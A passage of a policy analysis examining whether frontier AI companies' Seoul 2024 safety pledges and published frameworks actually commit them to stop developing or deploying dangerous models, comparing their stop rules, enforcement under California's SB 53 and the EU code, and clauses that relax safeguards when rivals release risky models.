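There is a decent case for letting companies set their own thresholds first. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, advise governments to begin with broad principles for frontier AI and make the rules more specific over time. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that regulators have limited expertise, and that developers are best placed to devise new safety practices. A detailed rule written too early might soon be out of date, or encourage companies to meet its wording without improving safety. On this view, a threshold that a company wrote for itself in 2024 could easily have been better than one a ministry wrote for it.

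But Schuett and colleagues pair this advice with close oversight by regulators and third parties, because they also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. The companies that signed the Seoul pledge got the freedom that this advice would give them, but not the oversight.

Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, made a different case for the thresholds in the press release. She thought international agreement on "red lines" was vital, and was excited that so many parties had agreed to set them out. Outsiders can hold a company to a published threshold, even one the company set itself, but only if the threshold stays the same or people notice when it changes. Some observers expected governments to settle the matter soon. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* said that companies and governments would define the thresholds before the French summit of early 2025, but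 governments had still not produced an authoritative set by January 2026.

The company also judges whether the remaining risk is below the threshold. ITPro reports that researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute warned about voluntary testing in general. They argued that existing evaluation methods are easy to manipulate, that small changes to a model can have big consequences, and that testing a model alone may reveal little about the products built on it. If so, a company that wants to release a model could easily reach a favourable estimate without lying. The researchers contrasted this with medicines, where the regulator sets the standard and has the final say on release. They called evaluation "meaningless" without the power to block a dangerous model.

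The signatories had agreed to consider outside test results "as appropriate", and Britain already had an AI Safety Institute to produce them. Four developers had agreed around the time of the Bletchley summit to let the institute test models before release, but Computer Weekly's article on the company commitments cites Politico's April 2024 report that three of them had yet to provide access. Even with full access, the institute could only advise. A company could read its findings, disagree, and release the model without breaking any Seoul commitment.

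The word "cannot" creates another difficulty, which none of the critics in these news reports raised. To show that mitigations cannot keep a risk below the threshold, a company has to rule out every combination of them, including safeguards that nobody has thought of yet. A company whose filters leave the risk at twice its limit can truthfully say that it has not finished trying, and it can say so again when the next filter fails. On this reading, nobody can ever show that the condition for stopping has been met, so nobody can show that the company has broken the pledge.

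For release, the "only if" rule answers this objection well. A company that is still looking for a safeguard has no assessment that would let it proceed, so it has to hold the model back while it looks. Nobody has to prove that the search is hopeless, because the burden of proof is on the company.

The pledge is weaker on development than on deployment, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a mitigation but also continues its development. A company could therefore keep working on a dangerous model for months in the name of making it safe, and some of that work might make it more capable. A company could close this gap by listing in advance the safeguards it will try and setting a date after which it will accept that they have failed, but the Seoul commitments do not require either step.

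Joseph Thacker, an AI engineer at the security company AppOmni, complained in Jackson's report that he "didn't see any mention of consequences". He was right, since the document provides for no penalties or inspectors. ControlAI, a campaign group, considered the commitments "broadly good" and thought none was especially weak, but wanted governments to assess companies' announcements, tell them when these were insufficient, and legislate "so that companies cannot back out". Jamie Moles of ExtraHop, another security vendor, was harsher in Infosecurity Magazine, calling the commitments "a classic case of empty promises". He objected to vague principles such as "trustworthy" and "ethical", but the pledge is much more specific than that. His request for rules that would make businesses accountable was better justified.

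Two supporters of the commitments had partly answered this in the press release. Ben Garfinkel, the director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help to "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Neither man claimed that the pledge could enforce itself, and Hendrycks in effect conceded the objection by treating it as a step towards binding law.

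Computer Weekly asked the responsible British government department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough given the trouble over access to models. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date.

### What stopping would cost

Even under a perfectly drafted pledge, it would be expensive for a company to stop developing or deploying a model, and most expensive when the pledge applies. All the Seoul commitments concern frontier models, so a model dangerous enough to trigger the pledge is also likely to be among the most valuable in the world. By the time tests reveal the danger, the company has usually paid for most of the training.

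Schuett and colleagues discuss self-regulation in general, not the pledge's stop rule. Without regulation, they expect the market to push developers to underinvest in safety, and more so if companies believe that the winner will take everything. They also point out that a developer does not bear the whole cost of the harm its model does, and that this cost might exceed what the developer could ever pay in compensation.

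Some invented numbers show how large the gap can be. Take the company stuck at a 0.2% yearly risk. Suppose that the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, that the company could pay at most $50 billion before it went bankrupt, and that holding the model back for a year would cost it $500 million in profit. Then, for a year on the market:

- The expected damage to everyone is 0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion.
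- The expected damage the company pays for is 0.2% × $50 billion = $100 million.

The company gains $400 million on average by releasing the model and leaves other people with $1.9 billion of expected damage, even if the courts work perfectly and make it pay everything it has. To release the model, managers need only be a little too willing to believe the lower of two risk estimates, even if they are neither reckless nor dishonest.

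This prediction could be wrong. Managers care about things other than expected profit, and most would presumably not want to gamble the company or anybody's life on a 0.2% chance. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had also planned for the cost of a pause and expected the commercial pressure to help it solve the safety problem. That reasoning is strongest if the problem can be solved in months. If nobody knows how to solve it, the company loses money for as long as it keeps its word, while rivals that signed nothing continue their work.

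### How companies kept an earlier set of promises

The critics were guessing, but there is some evidence on how AI companies treat voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on the eight commitments the Biden administration had obtained from 2023 onwards. Eight more companies had joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple had joined in July 2024.

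Wang and colleagues broke the commitments down into thirty yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. One is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. For every company and indicator, they looked for evidence in documents the company had published itself by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two team members independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

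The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the thirty indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. Nine of the companies were also among the sixteen that made the Seoul pledge in May 2024:

| Company | Score on the White House commitments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon | 67% |
| Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Cohere | 43% |
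| Inflection AI | 37% |

These nine average about 64%, which is better than the whole group but still leaves more than a third of the indicators without public evidence. Every one of the sixteen companies reported what its models could do, which helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. (This was some progress on the outside testing that had gone badly in Britain.)

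The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average could not exceed 21%.

A zero here means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence. It does not prove that a company broke its promise, since the company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. In other ways the scoring was generous. Companies got credit for any constructive step, even if they also took contrary ones. Most got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that generate them. The scores also do not show which steps companies took because of the commitments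 and which they would have taken anyway.

The study's larger limitation for the Seoul pledge is that none of the White House commitments required a company to stop anything. Most called for things like publishing a report or paying a bounty to people who find flaws, which are far smaller sacrifices than shelving a frontier model. The study therefore cannot show whether a company would stop. But companies' patchy record on these easier promises makes it hard to assume that they keep voluntary promises by default. It was reasonable, though still an extrapolation, for critics to expect worse on a more demanding one.

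Wang and colleagues blame the design of the White House commitments as well as the companies. The White House wrote vague promises and created no way to monitor them. The researchers recommend that future commitments be precise, tailored to each company and publicly verifiable. The Seoul pledge is better in some of these respects, because companies had to publish a framework, explain their thresholds and make it possible to assess whether a model had breached them, but it did not assign anyone to check.

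### Whether a public promise gains force anyway

The strongest case for the pledge is that a promise can start out unenforceable and become damaging to break. Garfinkel's reply relies on reputation. Some evidence suggests that such public scrutiny works in the technology industry. Wang and colleagues cite research by Kogen on a 2018 index that ranked technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. After reading internal documents and interviewing people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, Kogen found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use.

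Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can also make a company look responsible when it has changed nothing. The company gets good publicity on the day it signs, but its reputation would suffer for breaking the pledge only if someone found out. Outsiders can easily see that a company has not published a framework, but they have almost no way to see that somebody nudged a risk estimate from 0.12% to 0.09% during an internal review.

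Staff are better placed to notice a breach. An engineer who thinks a launch breaks a published rule can cite that rule in a meeting, which is more concrete than saying the model feels dangerous. But this helps only if the engineer is willing to risk their career, which is one reason legal protection matters.

Since 2025 the law has supplied some of what the Seoul text lacked. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue that trains models above a set level of computing power must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and applies mitigations, and how it reviews them before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. The act does not require a stop rule, but a company that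 ignores one in its own framework violates the act, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The act also protects employees working on these risks who report serious dangers or violations. A company can still remove its stop rule if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to the pledge. Companies can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety and security chapter must define in advance what level of systemic risk they accept, and may develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model, keeping it off the market or withdrawing it, and then reassess the risks before proceeding. Signatories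 therefore have a stop rule even if they never wrote one, but they still set the criteria for acceptable risk themselves. The legal force comes from the AI Act, under which the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For the invented company that stood to gain $400 million by releasing its model, a single Californian penalty of $1 million would barely affect the decision. If the company had a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, enough to make release unprofitable if it expected to pay. In California, a company that foresees trouble can avoid the penalty by weakening its stop rule before a model reaches it, because the act punishes a company for breaking its published rule, not for having a weak one.

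## How signatories wrote the pledge into their own frameworks, 2024 and 2025

California's law holds a company to its own framework, not to the Seoul text, so what each company copied from the Seoul text into its framework matters. The signatories had agreed to publish their frameworks by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic, a developer of coding models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares their frameworks.

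Six or eight signatories have no published framework, depending on whether documents from IBM and Samsung count. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, names six companies with none: 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI of China, Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. By March 2025, when METR linked to both documents in an earlier edition of its comparison, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, without a framework for managing severe AI risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. The stricter count of eight suits the pledge better, at least for IBM, because the pledge cannot work without thresholds for severe risks.

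*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research group SaferAI, names the same six companies. The paper mentions Anthropic's policy change of February 2026, so the six were about a year overdue when it was written, though any of them may have published a framework since. A company without a framework is still bound by the pledge, but because it has not announced its thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether its model has crossed one.

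The three Chinese companies on the list had a domestic framework they could follow. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released it in July 2025 as an example for other developers. Under the framework, a model that crosses a "red line" can face restrictions on further development or public release.

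Some of the published frameworks lack parts needed to carry out the pledge. METR finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all but those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. It finds conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Only six of the twenty signatories have all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. METR records whether a company has a halting condition, not how firm it is, so even this count is generous.

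### The wording of the stop rules

The table below gives the wording closest to the pledge in each framework except Anthropic's. METR quotes most of these passages in its December 2025 comparison. By then OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had revised their frameworks, while the other eight companies still had their first versions. The last column gives SaferAI's score for each company's commitment to pause development until its safeguards are good enough.

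| Company and version | Closest words to the pledge | Force | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Promises to stop development** | | | |
| Microsoft, first edition | "will pause development and deployment until the point at which mitigation practices evolve" | will | 25% |
| Meta, first edition | If a critical risk "cannot be mitigated, we will stop development" | will | 50% |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" | an instruction, under "guidelines" | 50% |
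| G42, first edition | Without the necessary security, "further capabilities development of the model must be paused" | must | 25% |
| Magic, first edition | Safety measures "include delaying or pausing development in the worst case" | will | 25% |
| **Clearly promises only to withhold deployment** | | | |
| Amazon, first edition | "will not deploy the model until we have identified and implemented" further safeguards | will | 25% |
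| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | External deployments happen "only after the appropriate governance function" accepts the safety case | only after | 10% |
| Naver, first edition | "should only deploy AI systems if those safeguards have proven effective" | should | 10% |
| xAI, August 2025 | Sets a maximum answer rate for deployment, and "may temporarily fully shut down" a system | may | 50% |
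| **Acts when it sees fit** | | | |
| Nvidia, first edition | "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" | when necessary | 25% |
| **No stop rule** | | | |
| Cohere, first edition | Lists filters and human review | none | 0% |

Most of the firm rules require a pause and specify when it ends, much like the clause Anthropic had written in 2023. Microsoft will resume when mitigation practices catch up with the risk, Magic when it has mitigated or contained the dangerous capability, and Amazon when it has put further safeguards in place. These companies therefore read the pledge's "cannot be applied" as "cannot yet be applied". None of the rules in the table commits a company to abandon a model permanently.

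Microsoft's wording is the closest to the original pledge. It covers development and deployment, applies to any risk that Microsoft "cannot sufficiently mitigate", and has no exception. Microsoft aims for a risk level no higher than medium after safeguards. For biological and similar weapons, a medium-risk model gives some help to someone with a doctorate in the field who wants to make a known weapon, while a high-risk model gives meaningful help to someone with an ordinary science education.

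G42 sets separate tests for deployment and development, which the Seoul text does not require. If G42 cannot protect a model well enough against misuse, it must restrict deployment, and if it cannot protect the weights well enough against theft, it must pause development. "Restricted" is weaker than "withheld", though, and would presumably allow G42 to offer the model to a few vetted customers.

Magic has a second rule that could stop work much sooner than the pledge would. Once its models score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability, Magic must have adequate tests for dangerous capabilities. If it doesn't, it "will halt further model development" until they are ready. This applies even if nobody has shown that a risk is impossible to mitigate.

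METR includes Nvidia among the companies with conditions for halting development, but the sentence it quotes contains no condition, so Nvidia would be consistent with it whether or not it paused. Cohere wrote no stop rule. It concentrates on risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and declines to cover nuclear weapons or self-replicating models because, it says, research into them lacks mature methods. That may be a reasonable view of the research, but Cohere had promised in Seoul to explain what it would do about severe risks. It lists filters without explaining what happens if they fail.

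### The same model at Meta and at Amazon

Suppose a model still in training lets small groups with little skill carry out complex laboratory work on biological weapons. No other tool lets them do it, and persistent users get past every filter the company has tried.

Meta has this among its threat scenarios, so the model would reach its critical threshold. As METR quotes the framework, Meta would pause development and then:

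1. Apply mitigations to bring the risk down to "moderate levels, to the extent possible".
2. Look for other barriers that would still prevent a catastrophe, such as the difficulty of obtaining a pathogen.
3. If it finds such a barrier, add new threat scenarios to the framework and assess the model again.
4. If it finds none, keep looking for mitigations, and not develop the model further until it has identified adequate ones.

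A model is at the high threshold if it would significantly help someone towards a threat scenario but not let them complete it. Meta will not release such a model until mitigations have reduced the risk to moderate, but can keep training it in the meantime. Development stops only if a model would let an attacker complete the scenario.

Step 3 is reasonable because people who do well in a simulated attack might still fail in a real one, and a model shouldn't be shelved over a threat scenario that missed an obvious obstacle. But it also lets Meta change the test after seeing the result, although the Seoul commitments refer to "pre-defined thresholds". A company under pressure to release a model has a strong incentive to find one more barrier. Meta would at least have to put the new scenario in its framework, where outsiders could judge it.

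The critical threshold also applies only if Meta cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". A model released for download has few safeguards that users cannot remove. If Meta ran the same model on its own servers, it could add filters, monitor use and ban users. If these measures were good enough, Meta could avoid the threshold by changing its release plan, without making the model less capable. That is sensible if Meta does keep the weights private.

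Under Amazon's framework, the same model would cross a Critical Capability Threshold. The development team would add safeguards and test the model again. Because users could still access the dangerous capability, Amazon would not deploy the model until it had found and implemented better safeguards. METR finds no condition in the framework for halting development, so Amazon could keep training the model or start on a more capable one.

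Amazon's approach has some merit. If no customer can use a model, an outsider can misuse it only by stealing it, and Amazon describes its defences against theft in more detail than anyone else. SaferAI gives it 74% for these measures, the highest score of the twelve, citing nearly three pages on matters such as encryption standards. A company confident in its security might see little point in halting research on a model it does not release.

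Amazon sets a threshold for models that can automate AI research, one of the three dangers it tracks. Such a model would do that work inside the company, so keeping it from the public would not stop it from speeding up the development of its successors. This is a weakness in Amazon's stop rule, which does not cover the risk unless Amazon counts use by its own staff as deployment.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

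OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches a "Critical" capability until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On its own, this rule would let OpenAI resume training once it had written down what the safeguards should be. But OpenAI also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while it develops a Critical model, so writing them down is probably not enough. Meta's rule has a similar gap, since Meta may resume once it has "identified" mitigations, whereas Amazon must have implemented them.

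As of April 2025, OpenAI had not written the Critical standard. It said it had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it got one, so it was planning to revise its stop rule before the rule could apply. Zach Stein-Perlman objected at the time, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

The new version of OpenAI's framework is also looser than the December 2023 beta in other respects. If a model is forecast to reach the Critical threshold, the framework calls for "extreme caution" and additional safeguards, but it no longer requires OpenAI to halt training until the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion in the framework, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, so findings about persuasion can no longer trigger a halt. It moved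 nuclear and radiological risks to a list of areas for further research.

Below the Critical level, the rule applies only to release. OpenAI will not deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risk. Its Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or, if it finds the safeguards inadequate, recommend better ones or different deployment conditions. The group must try to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

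Google DeepMind's first framework mentioned putting work "on hold", but the company then moved further from a rule about stopping work. It published version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, and version 3.0 on 22 September. In version 3.0, as METR quotes it, a model that has reached a critical level poses an acceptable risk for further development or deployment "if, for example", the company judges its safeguards and security adequate.

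Under the "only if" rule in the Seoul text, a model that fails the conditions must wait. Google DeepMind's passage uses "if", so it lists conditions that are sufficient for going ahead but does not say what happens to a model that fails them. The words "for example" suggest that other grounds might also be sufficient. Elsewhere, the document has a firmer rule for external deployment, the "only after" in the table, but nothing as firm for development.

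Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (April 2026), tightens the conditions by dropping "for example". But for models that people could misuse, adequate deployment safeguards are "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For models that could automate AI research, Google DeepMind also requires these safeguards for high-risk internal use, which closes the gap that Amazon leaves open.

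Under version 3.1, therefore, only weak security could hold up development of a dangerous model, and even this condition is not strong, because the company names a "recommended" level of security for each critical capability but may judge another level adequate. If Google DeepMind built the model in the example above and had no working filter, it could not release the model publicly, but it could keep training it under good security. METR counts Google DeepMind among the companies with a condition for halting development, which is fair only in reference to the security condition, and SaferAI's 10% seems more accurate.

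### Whether a reader could predict a decision to stop

SaferAI's study tries to measure what the frameworks commit companies to do. The researchers took 65 criteria from a risk management scheme that draws on aviation, nuclear power and finance. They sorted the criteria into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. They scored every company on each criterion, from 0% if its framework did not mention it to 100% if the framework could hardly be better, and scored "we may" lower than "we will". One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored the fourth, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

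Overall scores range from 34% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI down to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the companies' best provisions on each criterion would score 54%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI holds a young industry to standards that other industries developed over decades. They also cover only the written frameworks, so a company gets no credit for good practices it leaves out and loses no points for breaking its promises. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

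The overall ranking reveals very little about the pledge. The promise to put development on hold makes up a fifth of one part of the analysis group, and that part makes up 65% of the group. Its share of the total is:

0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20 = 3.25%

OpenAI scores 50% on this criterion, which contributes about 1.6 of its 33 points. If OpenAI deleted its stop rule, its overall score would fall only to about 31%.

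SaferAI gives no company more than 50% on the criterion itself. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI get 50%, five companies get 25%, Google DeepMind and Naver get 10%, and Cohere gets 0%. Some of these scores are hard to reconcile with the companies' wording. Microsoft gets 25% for saying it "will pause development and deployment", while xAI gets 50% for saying it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", a sentence SaferAI itself calls heavily hedged. xAI may score higher because SaferAI gives credit for withdrawing a model already in use, which it faults OpenAI for leaving out. But shutting down a running system is different from stopping the development of a new one, and METR does not list xAI among the companies that would halt development.

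SaferAI concludes that vague commitments make companies' decisions hard to predict. It blames discretionary phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which it says most frameworks use for pauses. This is a little harsh judging by the sentences in the table, where Microsoft, Meta, G42 and Amazon all use "will" or "must". The uncertainty comes mostly from the conditions that trigger the commitments. It is fairly clear what Microsoft has promised to do about a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, but readers have no way to know when it will decide that it has found one.

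To predict that, a reader would need to know how much risk the company tolerates. SaferAI found that no company states its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what chance of it would be too high. xAI uses a lower figure for misuse, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, also without a probability. None of the twelve companies has therefore published the numbers needed for a calculation like the one with the invented 0.1% limit.

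xAI comes nearest to a rule that an outsider could check. It will accept a model for deployment if the model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal test of biology and chemistry. SaferAI reports that no company specifies a measurable level for its deployment safeguards, but this looks like one. Anyone with the test results could predict whether the model would pass. The number does not show that the model is safe, though, since a user determined to build a weapon might need only a few answers. xAI's other limit is very lenient. On MASK, a test of honesty, a model can be dishonest in almost half the cases and still qualify.

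A prediction also fails if the company changes the rule. SaferAI compared xAI's February 2025 draft framework with the final version from August and found that xAI had changed "would" to "may" in many places and removed specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI gave no clear justification for the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it thought the old thresholds were badly chosen or merely inconvenient.

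Finally, the frameworks differ on who makes the decision. OpenAI still leaves it to the chief executive or a delegate, who may accept "any residual risks". Naver gives the final decision to its board or the board's risk management committee. At Amazon, the evaluation team reports a crossed threshold to the chief security officer, the lawyers, and the senior vice-president in charge of developing the model, who presumably has an interest in releasing it. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in version 2.0 of its framework and replaced them in version 3.0 with an unnamed "appropriate governance function". Nine of the twelve companies score 10% or less for having a board committee that oversees decisions about risk.

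## Exceptions for what competitors do, 2025

A company deciding whether to hold back a dangerous model may find that a rival already sells a similar one. The Seoul text does not mention this situation, so readers can take the pledge as unconditional or as leaving the question open. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each addressed it in frameworks published in early 2025. All three let a rival's model count in the company's favour, but at different points in the procedure and under very different conditions.

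### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI added its clause in version 2 of its framework, dated 15 April 2025, in a short section called "Marginal risk". It covers the possibility that another developer might "develop or release a system with High or Critical capability" without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. This, OpenAI writes, could raise the baseline risk of severe harm in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that it has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that capability, but only if:

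- it assesses that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this claim. (OpenAI's stated reason for this condition is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".)

*Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement, mentions only a rival that "releases a high-risk system", but under the framework itself it is enough for the rival to develop one. OpenAI can buy access to a released model and test it, but for an unreleased model it would normally have to rely on leaks, the rival's own disclosures or information from a government. The need for rigorous confirmation should therefore make it hard to relax safeguards over an unreleased model, but OpenAI does not define "rigorously" or ask an outsider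 to check.

Suppose the invented company from the earlier examples had this clause. With its safeguards, its model still has a risk of 0.2% a year, twice its limit, and a rival has released a model with no safeguards and a risk of 1%. The company can confirm this by testing the rival's model. It easily meets the third condition, because any safeguard is more protective than none. A public acknowledgement may be embarrassing but won't prevent the release. The decision then depends on whether the extra risk is "meaningful", which OpenAI also leaves undefined.

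The clause can also weaken OpenAI's rule on stopping development, because a halt ends sooner if a rival's behaviour lets OpenAI lower the standard that safeguards for a Critical model must meet. OpenAI does not promise to restore its requirements if the rival later improves its safeguards or withdraws the model.

Even if none of these conditions is met, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers rivals' models when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. It looks at "the baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how well other companies protect their models. This could make the group more or less cautious, and OpenAI does not have to announce which.

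OpenAI's capability thresholds do not depend on rivals' models. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A rival's newer model therefore cannot bring OpenAI's model back under the threshold, and can only affect how much protection OpenAI requires once a model has crossed it.

Fortune (2025) reported the day after publication that critics had objected to the competitor clause. The clause still appears to be in force. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify the company's newest model. The posts listed in OpenAI's *Safety* news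 section from 7 October to 9 November 2026 do not include a replacement.

OpenAI has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has no competitor clause. OpenAI uses it to comply with California's SB 53 and as its public summary for the European code of practice. In it, OpenAI says that it does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds mitigations that sufficiently minimize the risk. This rule is a useful check because it would still apply if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI decides what is acceptable under both frameworks.

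### Google DeepMind and Meta

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in February 2025, had a broader exception than OpenAI's, with no conditions. It said that the company's adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Read literally, this applied to the whole framework. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) called security "a collective-action problem", because one developer's measures lose much of their social value if others do not match them. An attacker who wants a dangerous model will steal the least protected one.

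In September 2025 Google DeepMind removed the words about its adoption of the framework's measures depending on others. Version 3.0 keeps a milder statement that the measures would effectively reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". This is a claim about what the measures can achieve and does not by itself permit the company to drop them.

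Version 3.1, the current one, has the same sentence, but other passages let Google DeepMind take rivals into account when it decides whether to accept a risk:

- **Release of a model that people could misuse.** One factor is what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. If similarly capable models have few mitigations, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".
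- **Security of the weights.** The company may accept less than its recommended level if its measures "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" with similar capabilities or risks.
- **Models that can automate AI research.** The factors for judging deployment safeguards do not include rivals' models, but the security exception still applies. For a model that can do the work of any Google team improving AI, the company recommends a very high level of security, then adds that the whole field must adopt it.

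Google DeepMind does not promise to confirm a rival's conduct rigorously or to announce when a rival's model has affected a decision. On security it only has to match its rivals, while OpenAI has to do better than the developer it is reacting to. Rivals' models are only one of several factors in Google DeepMind's judgment about release, and the company measures its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI. But release ultimately depends on whether the risk is "acceptable", and METR (2025) noted in the March edition of its comparison that there was no consensus on what that means. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that version 3.1 was the company's only update to the framework without a press release.

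Meta built the comparison with other tools in earlier in the process, by including the words "uniquely enable" in its critical threshold. Suppose Meta trains a model that lets novices make a biological weapon, and a rival's freely downloadable model already does the same. If "uniquely" means that no other existing tool can do it, Meta's model does not reach the critical threshold and Meta can continue developing it. Meta would presumably still withhold the model from release under its high threshold, although that threshold, read literally, describes a model that does not let attackers complete the scenario.

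Meta would not have to announce an exception, because it would not formally be making one. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired its own criteria for choosing which risks to track, including that the harm must be "net new". But OpenAI's baseline is what people could already do without frontier AI, for example with the tools of 2021, so it excludes other companies' recent models. Meta's framework was still in its first version when METR compared it with others in December 2025, but Meta may have revised it since.

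### What a second model adds

The absolute risk of the invented company's model is 0.2% a year, whatever the rival does. Its marginal risk depends on who would use it. If the two models would attract different attackers, the risks are roughly independent, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.002) = 1.198%

The total is about 1.2%, so the company's model adds nearly all of its own 0.2%. If every attacker who could succeed with the company's model would have used the rival's anyway, the total stays at about 1%.

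The truth is probably somewhere in between. Let $s$ be the share of the company's risk that would have occurred through the rival's model anyway. The marginal risk is then about 0.2% × (1 − $s$). If the company applies its 0.1% threshold to marginal risk, it can release the model whenever $s$ is more than a half. If $s$ is three quarters, for example, the model adds only 0.05%. If the company applies the threshold to absolute risk, it cannot release the model at any value of $s$, because the absolute risk is still 0.2%.

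Nobody can measure $s$ well. A sensible attacker would prefer the unguarded model, which raises $s$, but some attackers may already have an account with the careful company, or its model may be better at a step that the rival's gets wrong. A company that wants to release its model can therefore be optimistic about $s$, as it can about other estimates.

When risk is judged at the margin, two companies can each use the other's model to justify keeping their own. Suppose both have models with a risk of 0.2% that would attract exactly the same attackers. The total risk is also 0.2%, and withdrawing one model would not reduce it. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own model makes no difference, even though withdrawing both would remove the risk. OpenAI's third condition prevents this, since two companies cannot each be more protective than the other, but Google DeepMind's security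 exception does not, because two companies can match each other even at a poor level of security.

The marginal risk can also change after release. If the rival fixes its model, the careful company's model goes back to adding 0.2%, even though the company hasn't changed it. The company could then tighten its filters, but not if it had released the weights for download.

Absolute thresholds also have a weakness, because they apply to one model at a time. If five models each carry an independent risk of 0.2%, the total risk is 1 − 0.998⁵, or about 1%, the same as for the single unguarded rival. If all five companies improve their safeguards until each model's risk is just under the 0.1% threshold, the total is still about 0.5%, five times what each company considers intolerable. With twenty such models, one from each signatory, it is about 2%. Overlap between attackers would lower these totals,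 but no company's threshold limits the total, and neither do the Seoul commitments.

To keep the total risk from five independent models below 0.1%, each company would need a threshold of about 0.02%. A company that cared about the overall risk would therefore have a reason to become stricter as more developers reached the frontier. In their competitor provisions, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta treat other developers' models only as a reason to relax their own requirements.

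### Stopping and continuing as a game

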